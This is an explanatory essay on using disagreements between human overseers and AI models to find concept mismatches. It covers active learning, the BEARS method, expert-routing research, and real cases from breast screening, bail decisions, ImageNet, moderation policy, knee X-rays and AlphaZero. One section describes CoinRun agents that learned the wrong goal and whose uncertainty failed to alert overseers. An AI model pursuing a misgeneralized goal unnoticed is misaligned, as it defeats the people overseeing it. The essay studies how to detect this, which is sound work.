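However many models an overseer uses, people still have to answer some questions, and their time is limited. Active learning gets more information from each answer by letting the learner choose which cases people label, usually those that best separate its remaining hypotheses. The method of controversial stimuli applies the same idea, but a program creates the cases instead of picking them from an existing pool, as active learning usually does.

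Suppose the clerk calls a parcel damaged when more than a certain share of its contents is broken. The clerk has never specified that share, so the cut-off could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The delivery company wants to find the cut-off, then check whether the model uses the same one.

### Query by committee

In 1992, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Query by Committee*, proposed a general method for such problems. Their committee is an ensemble of hypotheses that all fit the answers so far. The method repeats four steps:

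1. Pick several hypotheses at random from those that fit every answer so far.
2. Search the unlabelled cases for one that half of the hypotheses classify as positive and the other half as negative.
3. Ask the overseer about that case.
4. Discard every hypothesis that gave the wrong answer, and start again with those that survive.

For example, the ensemble might contain cut-offs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. If 55% of a parcel's contents are broken, it counts as damaged under the first two cut-offs but not the other two. If the clerk says it isn't damaged, that rules out every cut-off below 0.55, including many that aren't in the ensemble.

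A question is worth most when it splits the surviving hypotheses evenly. If a share p of them predicts "damaged", the expected information from the answer, in bits, is:

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An even split gives one bit and a 90 to 10 split gives 0.47. A question on which all the hypotheses agree gives nothing.

With cut-offs, the best question to ask is about a case at the midpoint of the remaining interval. Ten such questions narrow the interval to 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1024, of the scale. If the clerk instead judges P parcels drawn uniformly at random from the scale, the remaining interval has an average length of 2/(P + 2), which is one sixth of the scale after ten parcels. It would take 2,046 random parcels to reduce that average to 1/1024.

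| How the company chooses ten parcels | Average share of the scale still uncertain |
|---|---|
| At random | 16.7% |
| At random from those that split an ensemble of two | 0.7% |
| At the midpoint each time | 0.1% |

The company can ask the model the same ten questions. If the clerk's cut-off is 0.62 and the model's is 0.55, the two disagree about every parcel in between, and the company has found a concept mismatch with very few human answers.

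Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, proved that the error falls exponentially with the number of questions whenever the questions from an ensemble of two keep yielding some minimum amount of information. But the advantage can take a while to appear. Seung and colleagues found that for a perceptron, a simple classifier that weighs up many features, an ensemble of two did little better than random cases until the number of questions exceeded roughly the number of features. Useful questions also take longer and longer to find. If the surviving hypotheses disagree about one parcel in a thousand, a program has to look through about a thousand parcels to find one worth showing to the clerk.

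### The region of disagreement

The region of disagreement is the set of cases on which at least two surviving hypotheses give different answers. When the hypotheses are cut-offs, it is the range between the most broken parcel the clerk has passed and the least broken parcel the clerk has called damaged. In the simplest kind of active learning, the learner goes through the cases in order and asks only about those in this region.

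How much this saves depends on how fast the region shrinks, which the disagreement coefficient measures. In *Rates of convergence in active learning*, Hanneke (2011) considers all the hypotheses that differ from the correct one on at most a share r of cases, and divides the share of cases on which at least two of them disagree by r. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all r. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes it as how much of the space is still ambiguous among nearly correct hypotheses, relative to their error.

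For a cut-off, the coefficient is 2, because a nearly correct cut-off can be slightly too high or slightly too low. It can be far larger for other concepts. Say the clerk also calls a parcel "repairable" if between 40% and 41% of its contents are broken. Hanneke shows that the coefficient for an interval of width w is 1/w or 4, whichever is larger, so here it is 100. A hypothesis that places a tiny interval anywhere on the scale is wrong about barely more than 1% of parcels, but together such hypotheses disagree about every parcel. Their disagreement therefore gives almost no guidance about where to look until the clerk happens to meet a repairable parcel. This makes a mismatch over a rare kind of case hard to find by this method.

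### When the overseer's answers are wrong

The figure of 1/1024 holds only if the overseer's answers are correct and the overseer's concept is among the hypotheses the learner can consider.

Suppose the clerk's cut-off is really 0.6, but the first parcel is half broken and the clerk mistakenly calls it damaged. The search moves to the lower half of the scale. The clerk correctly passes the next nine parcels, and the search ends just below 0.5, apparently accurate to a thousandth. The nine identical answers are a clue, since such a run would happen by chance only once in 512 times. But no answer contradicts the mistake, because the search never returns to the upper half. With random parcels, one in ten would fall between 0.5 and 0.6, and the clerk would normally pass it, which would conflict with the first verdict.

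Slips are common enough to matter. Participants in Marti and colleagues' experiment changed about 12% of their answers when asked again. If independent slips caused all of those changes, about 6% of the answers were slips, and about half of all runs of ten answers would contain at least one.

Hanneke proved that some active learning algorithms can learn faster than random sampling even when some answers are wrong, if the disagreement coefficient is finite and few cases are so borderline that the answer is close to a coin toss. But active learning often selects borderline cases.

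*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested a range of active-learning methods for training models to answer questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, the methods generally did no better than choosing questions at random. They tended to choose groups of questions that the models couldn't learn from. Some of these questions required outside knowledge, such as what a symbol on a blanket means. Others were underspecified, such as "What is on the shelf?" when several things were on it. Active learning became more efficient as the researchers removed these questions from the pool.

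One way to avoid this problem is to ignore uncertainty that every member of an ensemble shares:

disagreement = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the members

If two models both give "damaged" a probability of 0.5, the average prediction is as uncertain as each model's own, and the disagreement is 0. If one gives it 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5 but each model is nearly certain, so the disagreement is 0.92 bits. A scratched lid might produce the first pattern, and a difference over whether dents count as damage might produce the second. But models can also be confident in different wrong answers to a question that has no good answer, and one of the methods that Karamcheti and colleagues tested, which works on this principle, also favoured the unlearnable questions.

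The models in an ensemble can also all agree on cases where people disagree. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight image classifiers with human labels on two datasets. The models all agreed but the people didn't on 50.4% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10H and 33.5% of the images in FER+, a set of faces labelled by emotion. An overseer who reviewed only the images on which the models disagreed would miss these cases.

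The figure for photographs is less striking than it looks, because 51 people labelled each photograph and a single dissenter was enough to count it as divided. People were unanimous on 35.7% of the photographs, which is what we would expect if each person had pressed the wrong button 2% of the time. But dissenters tended to choose related categories, such as cat and dog, so slips can't explain all the disagreement. The result for faces is stronger evidence, since at most ten people labelled each face.

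### When the overseer's concept is missing

Now suppose that the learner can measure only the depth of a dent and considers only hypotheses of the form "damaged if the dent is deeper than c", while the clerk still judges by the contents. Ten midpoint questions will nevertheless narrow c to an interval of length 1/1024, because any answer halves the remaining interval. The clerk would appear to have a very precise cut-off even if he answered by tossing a coin.

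Random parcels could expose the problem. Eventually the clerk would pass a deeply dented box and call a slightly dented one damaged, and no cut-off fits both answers. When no hypothesis fits the clerk's answers, at least one of the two assumptions must be false. The company can then show the clerk the same parcels again, because a conflict caused by a slip will probably disappear, while one caused by a missing concept will keep recurring.

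Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analysed how much harm a missing concept does. Active learning relies on its hypotheses twice, once to choose the cases and once to learn from them, so a faulty set of hypotheses can do damage both times. They split the learner's squared error into three parts:

(learned − truth)² = (best − truth)² + (learned − best)² + 2(best − truth)(learned − best)

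Here "best" is the prediction of the best available hypothesis, and the researchers average each part over the cases the learner will later meet. If the truth is 10, the best prediction is 12 and the learned prediction is 13, the squared error is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. If the learned prediction is 11 instead, the squared error is 4 + 1 − 4 = 1. Both learned predictions differ from the best one by 1, but in the first case that difference adds to the best prediction's own error, and in the second it partly cancels it.

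Choosing only the most informative cases does nothing to keep the errors from adding up. Tang and colleagues therefore also favoured cases that resembled those the learner would meet later and that were likely to push its errors in opposite directions. In their experiments, this did better than choosing cases for informativeness alone. The 2025 analysis in *Interactive Machine Learning* is more cautious and keeps a larger set of hypotheses so that the best one is never discarded. Its guarantee holds only if the best hypothesis is already about as close to the truth as the learner needs to get. A model that measures dents when the clerk cares about vases doesn't meet that condition.

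### Making an ensemble disagree about concepts

An ensemble can't expose a mistaken meaning that all its members share. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* by training the members to disagree.

BEARS is meant for systems prone to reasoning shortcuts, such as a car that confuses pedestrians with red lights but always stops when it should. It trains the members of an ensemble one after another, rewarding each for correct final answers and for concepts that differ from those of earlier members. One member might then label both pedestrians and red lights "red light", while another labels both "pedestrian". They agree about when to stop and about green lights. Averaging their labels gives an even split between "pedestrian" and "red light", so the overseer can see that the training data don't settle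 these two concepts.

In one test, the systems added handwritten digits from 0 to 4, in pairs chosen so that only the meaning of 0 could be worked out from the sums. Ordinary systems got at least 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the concepts, and were very confident about both. The average gap between their confidence in a concept and their accuracy was about 70 percentage points. BEARS reduced the gap to 36–38 points, and was uncertain about every digit except 0. Ordinary ensembles, without the reward for differing concepts, only reduced it to 64–69 points. On real driving scenes, BEARS reduced the gap from 84 to 58 points, so the system was still far too confident.

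The researchers then used this uncertainty to choose which concepts people should label. The task was to decide whether pictures of coloured shapes followed the same rule. After 50 questions, the system with BEARS identified more than 90% of the concepts correctly. That figure levelled off at about 75% when questions were chosen at random or by an ordinary system's own uncertainty. All of these systems gave accurate final answers throughout.

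BEARS shows which concepts the training data leave ambiguous, but not which ones a particular model has wrong. A self-driving car might recognise pedestrians correctly even though another model trained on the same data could confuse them with red lights. The method also needs a list of human concepts and a known rule connecting them to the answers. An overseer can use it to decide which concepts to ask about, but a person still has to say what those concepts mean.

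### Agents that learned the wrong goal

A model could also decide when to consult the overseer. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), using CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the level during training but could be anywhere in the test. The agent often jumped over it and kept running right, because it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

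The researchers let the agent hand control to an expert, another AI agent trained on the test levels. They first had it ask for help whenever it was unsure which move to make. This improved its results, but the agent mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when the coin was in front of it. Asking when the image or the agent's internal activity was unusual worked somewhat better. But asking at random moments clearly beat the methods based on uncertainty and did about as well as those based on unusualness.

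To find out why, they trained two policies directly on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. One received the game's images, and the other received only the agent's internal activity.

| What the policy could see | Asked for help when the coin was visible | Asked for help when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| The image | 11.4% of the time | 0% of the time |
| The agent's internal activity | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% of the time |

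The policy with the images made requests about the coin, while the other made requests near ledges, where there was often a coin, but these didn't seem to depend on the coin. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent probably had no internal representation of the coin. Running right had always been enough in training. An agent with no concept of a coin can't be uncertain about where the coin is, so its uncertainty can't help the overseer find the mistake.

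*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 19 environments, including other games and robotic tasks. No method was best in more than three of them, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. In 15 of the 19, policies trained on the test tasks did better when they could see the raw observations than when they had only the agent's internal features or outputs. This suggests that whatever decides when to consult the overseer needs access to the raw observations. The experts were simulated, so the results don't show how well people would do in that role.

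### Routing by disagreement

A stronger model could provide that second view. In routing, a small model answers most requests and passes some to a larger, more expensive one. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, choose which requests to pass on without knowing any correct answers. Their score combines two signals:

score = P(strong model's answer differs from the weak model's) − P(two answers from the strong model differ)

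Suppose the strong model answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the weak model has answered B. The models disagree with probability 0.9, and two answers from the strong model differ with probability 0.18, so the score is the difference, 0.72. On another question, the strong model is only guessing and spreads its answers evenly over ten options, one of which the weak model has chosen. Both probabilities are then 0.9, so the score is 0.

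Ideally, the router would use the probability that the strong model is right minus the probability that the weak model's answer is right. The score equals this difference if the correct answer has the same distribution as the strong model's answers. A better strong model comes closer to meeting this condition.

The researchers sampled answers from both models in advance and trained small predictors of the two signals. In use, the router therefore doesn't have to run the strong model to decide whether to call it. They tested the method on maths problems (MATH-500), database queries (Spider) and programming tasks (AceCode). This table shows the percentage of correct answers when the router could pass on 20% of the tasks and the weak model gave one answer to each:

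| How the router chose | MATH-500 | Spider | AceCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No routing | 38.0 | 49.9 | 44.7 |
| Weak model's own uncertainty | 46.8 | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Predictor trained on correct answers | 46.0 | 60.1 | 50.1 |
| Disagreement between the models | 46.4 | 60.5 | 51.8 |
| Disagreement minus the strong model's self-disagreement | 51.3 | 60.8 | 51.9 |
| Best possible choice | 57.8 | 69.8 | 64.6 |

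Subtracting the strong model's self-disagreement helped considerably on the maths problems but hardly at all on the other two. The score beat a predictor trained on correct answers, because that predictor estimated only whether the weak model was wrong, not whether the strong model would do better.

Noorani and colleagues also tested agents that shopped on a simulated website or called software tools over several turns. At each step, the router decided whether to use the strong model's action. Both versions of the disagreement signal did better than the best alternative that didn't require correct answers. The subtraction helped in the shopping task, where the strong model was very capable, but made no significant difference in the tool task, where the strong model struggled too.

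These results show that disagreement can find likely errors, but the method treats the strong model's answers as correct. Suppose the strong model labels every dented parcel damaged, while the weak model judges by the contents, as the clerk does. For a dented box with an intact vase, the models always disagree and the strong model always gives the same answer. The score is therefore 1, the highest possible, and the router would replace the weak model's correct answer with the strong model's wrong one.

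Even when the strong model is right, a high score doesn't show why the weak model differs, and neither does high surprise in Gorbett and Jana's method. The subtraction removes only one possible cause, random variation in the strong model's answers. To conclude that the two models have different concepts of "damaged", the company would still need a pattern across many disputed parcels, such as a dent in each.

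## Recorded disagreements between experts and AI, and who was right

Researchers have compared experts with AI models on many real cases from hospitals, courts and online platforms. These records can show what usually explains a disagreement, as long as there is other evidence of who was right. A biopsy can show whether a suspected cancer is real, but doctors biopsy only some patients. For the label on a photograph, the best available check may be to ask a panel to look again.

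### Breast screening

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) reported on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The radiologists could choose whether to use an AI system.

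The system had a "safety net" for mammograms that the AI rated highly suspicious. The radiologist first read the images without a warning. If the radiologist found nothing suspicious, the software showed an alert, marked the region that triggered it and prompted a second look. Each alert therefore recorded a disagreement between the radiologist and the AI, and the radiologist could then accept or reject the alert.

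At least one radiologist used the AI software for 260,739 of the women. The AI rated 3,959 of their examinations (1.5%) highly suspicious, and the software showed an alert for 2,233 of them. It showed no alert for the rest because the radiologist had already found something suspicious.

| What happened after the alert | Examinations | Who was right? |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist rejected it | 1,156 | Unknown |
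| The radiologist accepted it, but the woman had no recall | 536 | Unknown |
| The woman had a recall, and doctors confirmed no cancer | 337 | Apparently the radiologist's first reading |
| The woman had a recall, and doctors confirmed cancer | 204 | The AI |

The AI was right in at least 9% of all disagreements, and in 38% of those that led to a recall. By comparison, 14.5% of all recalls in this group found cancer. But people overruled the AI in three quarters of the disagreements, and it isn't yet known whether they were right. Eisemann and colleagues plan to look at the rejected alerts again after two to three years, when some of the missed cancers should have been diagnosed.

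Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. The most natural explanation is overseer error, meaning that the radiologist overlooked a region and then recognised it as suspicious once the software pointed it out. This suggests that the radiologist and the AI agreed on what a suspicious region looks like. But the counts don't include the radiologists' reasons, and some may have seen the region the first time, thought it harmless, and then deferred to the software.

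In the other direction, radiologists sent 8,032 of the 154,891 examinations in this group that the AI had tagged as normal to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. The totals of 204 and 20 cancers are not a fair comparison of how well the AI and the radiologists spotted cancer. The AI raised an alert only for the most suspicious 1.5% of examinations, while radiologists sent 12.4% to a conference, so many more of their suspicions were bound to be false alarms. The radiologists could also see the "normal" tags before they started reading, which may have made them less likely to look for cancers the AI had missed.

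Of the 204 cancers, 61 (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells haven't spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 20% of all cancers found in the group. Some of these would never have become invasive, so even when a biopsy confirms that the AI was right about cancer being present, finding it may do the woman no good. Whether such a case counts as a success depends on what the screening is for.

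Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same number of women. These figures are estimates that the researchers adjusted statistically, because examinations were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Some radiologists used the AI software for the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest.

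Longer follow-up can settle more of the disputes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* applied Google's mammography AI to 115,973 old mammograms from five British screening services and used 39 months of follow-up. The AI detected 54.1% of the cancers and gave false alarms for 5.7% of women without cancer, compared with 43.7% and 4.8% for the first human reader. It also flagged 25% of the "interval" cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a mammogram has been read as clear. In those cases, the AI's warning was at least worth checking, although the tumour may have grown after the mammogram.

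When the same researchers ran the AI at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care, its scores shifted and they had to reset its threshold. Before the reset, some of its disagreements with radiologists could have come from the threshold alone.

### Bail and missing outcomes

A judge who decides whether to jail a defendant before trial has to predict what the defendant would do if released. If the judge jails the defendant, nobody finds out whether that prediction was right, whereas a woman whose cancer both the radiologist and the conference dismissed will probably learn of it eventually. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, and had to deal with two problems that affect most comparisons of this kind.

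It can be hard to tell who was right because the records show crimes only for the defendants whom judges released. Suppose the algorithm rates 100 defendants as high risk. A judge jails 80 of them and releases 20, and four of those 20 commit a crime. That rate looks low for a high-risk group, but it doesn't prove the algorithm wrong, because the judge may have released the 20 safest, perhaps after seeing in court that a defendant had a supportive family. If the judge had released all 100, anywhere from 4 to 84 of them could have committed a crime.

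The same calculation applies to the German alerts. If no recalled woman had a cancer that the tests missed, the 2,233 alerts could include between 204 and 1,896 cancers. The true figure is probably near the bottom of that range, since experts had looked at the images again and dismissed them, but the counts alone can't show this.

Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants, 15 of whom commit a crime, and a strict judge releases 80 out of 100, 12 of whom do. The algorithm then picks the ten riskiest of the 90 whom the lenient judge released. If six of those ten committed a crime, jailing them would have left 80 people released and nine crimes, three fewer than under the strict judge. This comparison uses only defendants whose outcomes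 are known, so it leaves out the ten whom even the lenient judge jailed.

In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, following the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. So the judges seem to have predicted less accurately than the algorithm in many of the disagreements, even though only they could see the defendant.

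The other problem is that judges may have aims that the algorithm was never given. A judge who cares most about violence might release a likely shoplifter and jail someone who is less likely to reoffend but more likely to hurt somebody. Both decisions would be mistakes by the standard of an algorithm that predicts crime of any kind. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked whether their algorithm's gains worsened other outcomes judges might care about. They found that it could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. Concern about violence or racial disparities therefore can't explain why the judges did worse, but judges may have other aims that nobody recorded.

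A judge and an algorithm can agree about the risk and disagree about the decision. If both give a defendant a 30% chance of committing a crime, a judge who accepts risks of up to 35% will release the defendant, but a rule that accepts only 25% will not. To tell whether their predictions also differ, we can compare the crime rates among the defendants each would release, at the same release rate. The crime rates will be equal if the judge overrides the algorithm only because of a greater tolerance for risk, but if their predictions differ, the better predictor will have the lower crime rate.

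In the parcel example, one clerk might refuse a refund because they think the vase is intact, while another might think it's probably broken but refuse because the vase was cheap. The company would have to record each clerk's prediction separately from the decision to tell these disagreements apart.

### Photographs with the wrong label

In some disagreements, no later event shows who was right. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs long used to test image classifiers. Each photograph originally had one label from a list of 1,000 categories. By 2022, the best classifiers gave that label about 90% of the time, and it was no longer obvious that the rest of their answers were wrong.

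Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed every apparent mistake that one of these classifiers made on 20,000 photographs (*When does dough become a bagel?*, 2022). Earlier researchers had given many of the photographs several acceptable labels, but in 676 cases the classifier's answer matched none of the accepted labels. A panel of five looked at those photographs, discussed the ones they disagreed about, and voted.

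| The panel's verdict | Share of the 676 apparent mistakes |
|---|---|
| The classifier was right, the answer was unclear, or the original label was faulty | 44% |
| Minor mistake, which even trained people might debate | 33% |
| Major mistake, obvious to anyone who understands the categories | 23% |

The disagreements in the first row have several causes. Someone had labelled a photograph of a bee-fly "bee", and the classifier answered "fly". A bee-fly is a kind of fly, so the human label was wrong. In another case, the photograph showed an unbaked bagel. The human label was "dough" and the classifier answered "bagel", and the categories don't settle which is correct.

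A second classifier made 198 predictions that nobody had reviewed before. The panel judged 82 of them correct and found a problem with the image or its original label in another ten. The share was similar on a newer set of photographs, where 47 of 100 sampled predictions that had been counted as mistakes were either correct or involved faulty labels.

Sometimes the classifier had detected something that people missed. It labelled a yellow car as a taxi although the car had no obvious taxi sign. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of taxis there, and found the same model of car with the same style of number plate. The panel looked for this information only because of the disagreement.

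The panel also judged each category's boundaries mainly by the other ImageNet photographs with that label, even when these didn't match their own understanding of the word. "Bakery", for instance, covered almost any baked food, whether or not the photograph showed a shop. A classifier that used the everyday meaning of "bakery" would have scored lower.

In 64% of the 378 mistakes that remained, the classifier confused similar things, such as two breeds of dog. Another 14% involved something that had no category of its own. For example, the classifier called a chinchilla a hamster, but chinchillas aren't among the 1,000 categories. It had no way to give the right answer, so the mistake doesn't show that its concept of a hamster includes chinchillas.

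About 14% were "spurious correlations", where the classifier seemed to rely on the surroundings or an irrelevant feature. These come closest to a concept mismatch. Vasudevan and colleagues looked up the training photographs most similar to each test photograph, as measured by the classifier's internal activity. In one case involving dishwashers, eight of the ten nearest photographs showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view. In a case involving a shovel, all ten showed shovels standing upright outdoors, and the test set had no other photograph of a hammer in that position. The classifier may have learned to associate "dishwasher" with dirty dishes and "shovel" with a tool standing in the ground.

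One photograph is not enough to establish this, however, and the panel found no consistent pattern in which categories the classifier confused. Most confused pairs occurred only once or twice, and the most common occurred five times. This is weak evidence against widespread mismatches, because 20,000 photographs in 1,000 categories is only about 20 per category, and a mistaken rule about tools standing upright would rarely cause more than one error.

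The panel members could see the classifier's answer and the original label while they decided, which may have influenced them. They also reviewed only the photographs on which the classifiers disagreed with the accepted labels. If a classifier had called the bee-fly a bee, its answer would have matched the faulty label, and the panel would not have reviewed the photograph.

### Unclear wording in moderation policies

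The dough and the bagel show that a disagreement can expose a gap in the definition instead of a fault in either party. Online platforms can make use of this, because their moderators apply written policies that somebody can rewrite. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) described a method for finding unclear passages:

1. Policy experts write a policy and label a small set of examples according to it.
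2. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. The experts look at the examples on which the labels differ and ask GPT-4 for its reasons.
4. They clarify any ambiguous wording, then repeat the process until they are satisfied with the policy.

Suppose the delivery company's policy promises a refund for "damaged parcels". The clerk classes a box with a scratched lid as undamaged, and the model flags it as damaged. If the model's explanation is that the policy doesn't exclude the packaging, the company can add a sentence that does. The clerk never needed that sentence because he had always assumed the packaging didn't count.

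OpenAI reported that the method cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours. It did not say how many of the differences came from unclear wording and how many from mistakes by GPT-4 or the experts. The method also relies on the model's explanations of its own labels, so the experts should check that new wording changes the labels as expected from those explanations.

Repeating the process until the labels match is also risky when there are only a few examples, because the experts might end up with wording that produces the right labels on those examples and the wrong ones elsewhere. They would need to label new examples to find out.

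OpenAI has since built models specifically to classify text according to written policies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an open-weight version that works with any policy a developer supplies and can explain its borderline decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes the company's internal counterpart, Safety Reasoner, as a core part of its safety systems. For sensitive subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then judges it against a detailed set of categories. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded it for consistent judgments.

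Written policies haven't replaced labelled examples. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* describes a separate moderation model whose training data came from a repeated cycle of real content, active learning, expert labelling and artificial examples. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons from the policy. The model may misread the policy or reason badly about it, or the experts' labels may contain distinctions that the experts never wrote down. If the labels do contain such distinctions, some disagreements will remain however carefully the model reads, and the experts could learn something about their own concept from each one.

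### Knee pain and an incomplete grade

Experts can also share a clear, written definition that leaves something out. Radiologists use the standard Kellgren–Lawrence grade to rate osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4, based on certain kinds of damage on an X-ray. Its developers worked decades ago with white British patients. In the United States, Black patients report considerably more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Many researchers had attributed the extra pain to causes outside the knee, such as stress, but the grade might also be missing damage inside the knee.

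To test this, researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-ray observations, mainly to predict how much pain the patients reported. They then tested it on 11,320 observations from 1,295 other patients. On a pain scale from 0 to 100, the average scores of Black patients and other patients differed by 10.6 points.

| | Standard grade | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in pain that it explains | 10% | 16% |
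| Racial difference left after adjusting for it | 9.7 points | 6.1 points |
| Share of the racial difference that it accounts for | 9% | 43% |

The network's score also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, which suggests that the network wasn't just recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. When the researchers left Black patients out of the training set, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial difference in pain as the grade did, compared with 4.9 times as much with diverse training sets of the same size.

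The network was measuring something besides the damage that radiologists grade. The grade and the other features that radiologists commonly record explained only 73% of the variation in its scores. Adding a knee's grade to its score did not significantly improve predictions of pain.

If "severity" means damage that hurts, the standard grade is an incomplete version of the concept, and its disagreement with the network revealed this. A radiologist could reply that the grade was only meant to record structural changes in the joint. The grade and the network would then be measuring different things under one name. Chalmers's test is to bar the disputed word. Without the word "severity", both sides can accept that the X-ray contains information about pain that the grade leaves out.

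The choice of meaning still affects patients, because people with higher grades are more likely to receive a knee replacement. The researchers estimated that if doctors used the network's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. This assumes that surgery would help these patients, which the study didn't test.

The researchers could not identify which features of the knee the network used, so radiologists can't add them to the grade. The network also left most of the variation in pain unexplained. Training it to predict pain, rather than the radiologists' grades, allowed it to pick up features that the grades omit. A network trained only to reproduce the grades would have agreed with the radiologists more often but missed the same features they did.

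### Chess concepts from a machine

In chess, researchers have tried to teach people the missing concept, which the knee study could not do. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. When it disagrees with a grandmaster about the best move, we can usually assume that AlphaZero is right, but it is harder to explain why the grandmaster missed the move.

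*Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023) lists three possible sources of an AI's superiority: computing power, new ways of reasoning with knowledge people already have, and knowledge people lack. The researchers were interested in the second and third. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that might represent concepts. They kept those that another AI could learn from examples and that contained something absent from human games. For each concept, they selected chess positions in which AlphaZero's move depended on it.

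In the published version of this work, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) tested the concepts on four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players first tried to solve some positions by themselves, then studied positions along with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better after studying the solutions.

This design helps separate a missing concept from a lack of computing power. A grandmaster can't learn to calculate as many moves as AlphaZero by looking at a few examples, but might learn an idea from them. If the players had only lacked computing power, studying the solutions shouldn't have helped them with new positions.

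But the improvement has other possible explanations. The players may have become used to this kind of puzzle, or learned that the answer was likely to be a surprising move, without learning a new concept. The last set of positions may also have been easier. A comparison with players who had spent the same time studying ordinary puzzles would help to rule these out. The players may also have thought of AlphaZero's idea at the start and rejected it, since strong players often find it harder to choose between ideas than to come up with them. In that case they already had the concept but lacked the calculation needed to see that it worked.

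Schut and colleagues describe the study as a small, preliminary proof of concept. With four players, it can't show how often a surprising move from AlphaZero reflects an idea that people lack. But it suggests that we can test a particular case by trying to teach people the idea and checking whether they can then predict AlphaZero's moves in new positions.

### The causes compared

The six cases differ in how anyone could tell who was right, which limits what each can show about the cause.

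| Case | What settled the question | Who was right | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening alerts | Further tests, for recalled women only | The AI in 204 of 541 recalls; the rest mostly unknown | Overlooked signs of cancer, false alarms by the AI |
| Bail | Crimes by released defendants | The algorithm predicted better overall | Judges' errors, and possibly aims that nobody recorded |
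| ImageNet | A panel's second look | The accepted labels in 56% of cases | Model errors, wrong labels, vague categories |
| Content moderation | Experts' judgment | No figures | Unclear wording, errors on either side |
| Knee pain | Patients' own reports | The network predicted pain better | A human concept that left something out |
| Chess | AlphaZero's greater strength | AlphaZero, by assumption | Ideas that people lacked, or too little calculation |

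The percentages can't be combined into a general rate at which experts or AI models are right. The alerts covered only cases in which the AI was highly confident, and the ImageNet panel reviewed its cases after earlier checks had removed many of the faulty labels. Researchers also tend to publish cases that turned out to be interesting, so these six can't show how common each cause is.

Ordinary causes can explain most of the individual disagreements that anyone examined closely. The clearest signs of a difference in concepts came from the studies of knees and chess positions. In both, the researchers compared many judgments at once instead of interpreting a single dispute, and the human concept seems to have been the narrower one.

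Neither of those two models had to sort cases as experts did, because the network learned mainly from patients' reports of pain and AlphaZero learned from the results of its own games. The ImageNet classifiers, by contrast, learned from human labels, and the German screening AI learned from radiologists' reports and annotations as well as biopsies. Two cases of each kind are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the earlier warning that training a model to match people's judgments can hide a mismatch between its concepts and theirs.

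Most of these records also leave out cases where the expert and the AI agreed and were both wrong. The British mammograms are an exception, because the researchers followed every woman, whether or not anyone had suspected cancer. The AI flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. The radiologists and the AI had both cleared the mammograms for the other three quarters, so comparing their verdicts would have given no warning. Many of those tumours were probably too small to see at the time or had not yet formed.

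## How an overseer could use the signal

The researchers who compared experts with AI in hospitals and courts had thousands of finished cases and plenty of time. A clerk who disagrees with the model about a parcel needs a quicker way to find out why. The procedure below combines steps from separate pieces of research, and nobody has tested the whole sequence.

1. Give the overseer and the model the same information about the case.
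2. Record the overseer's probability before showing the model's, and keep the overseer's answer from the model.
3. Measure the gap between the two probabilities.
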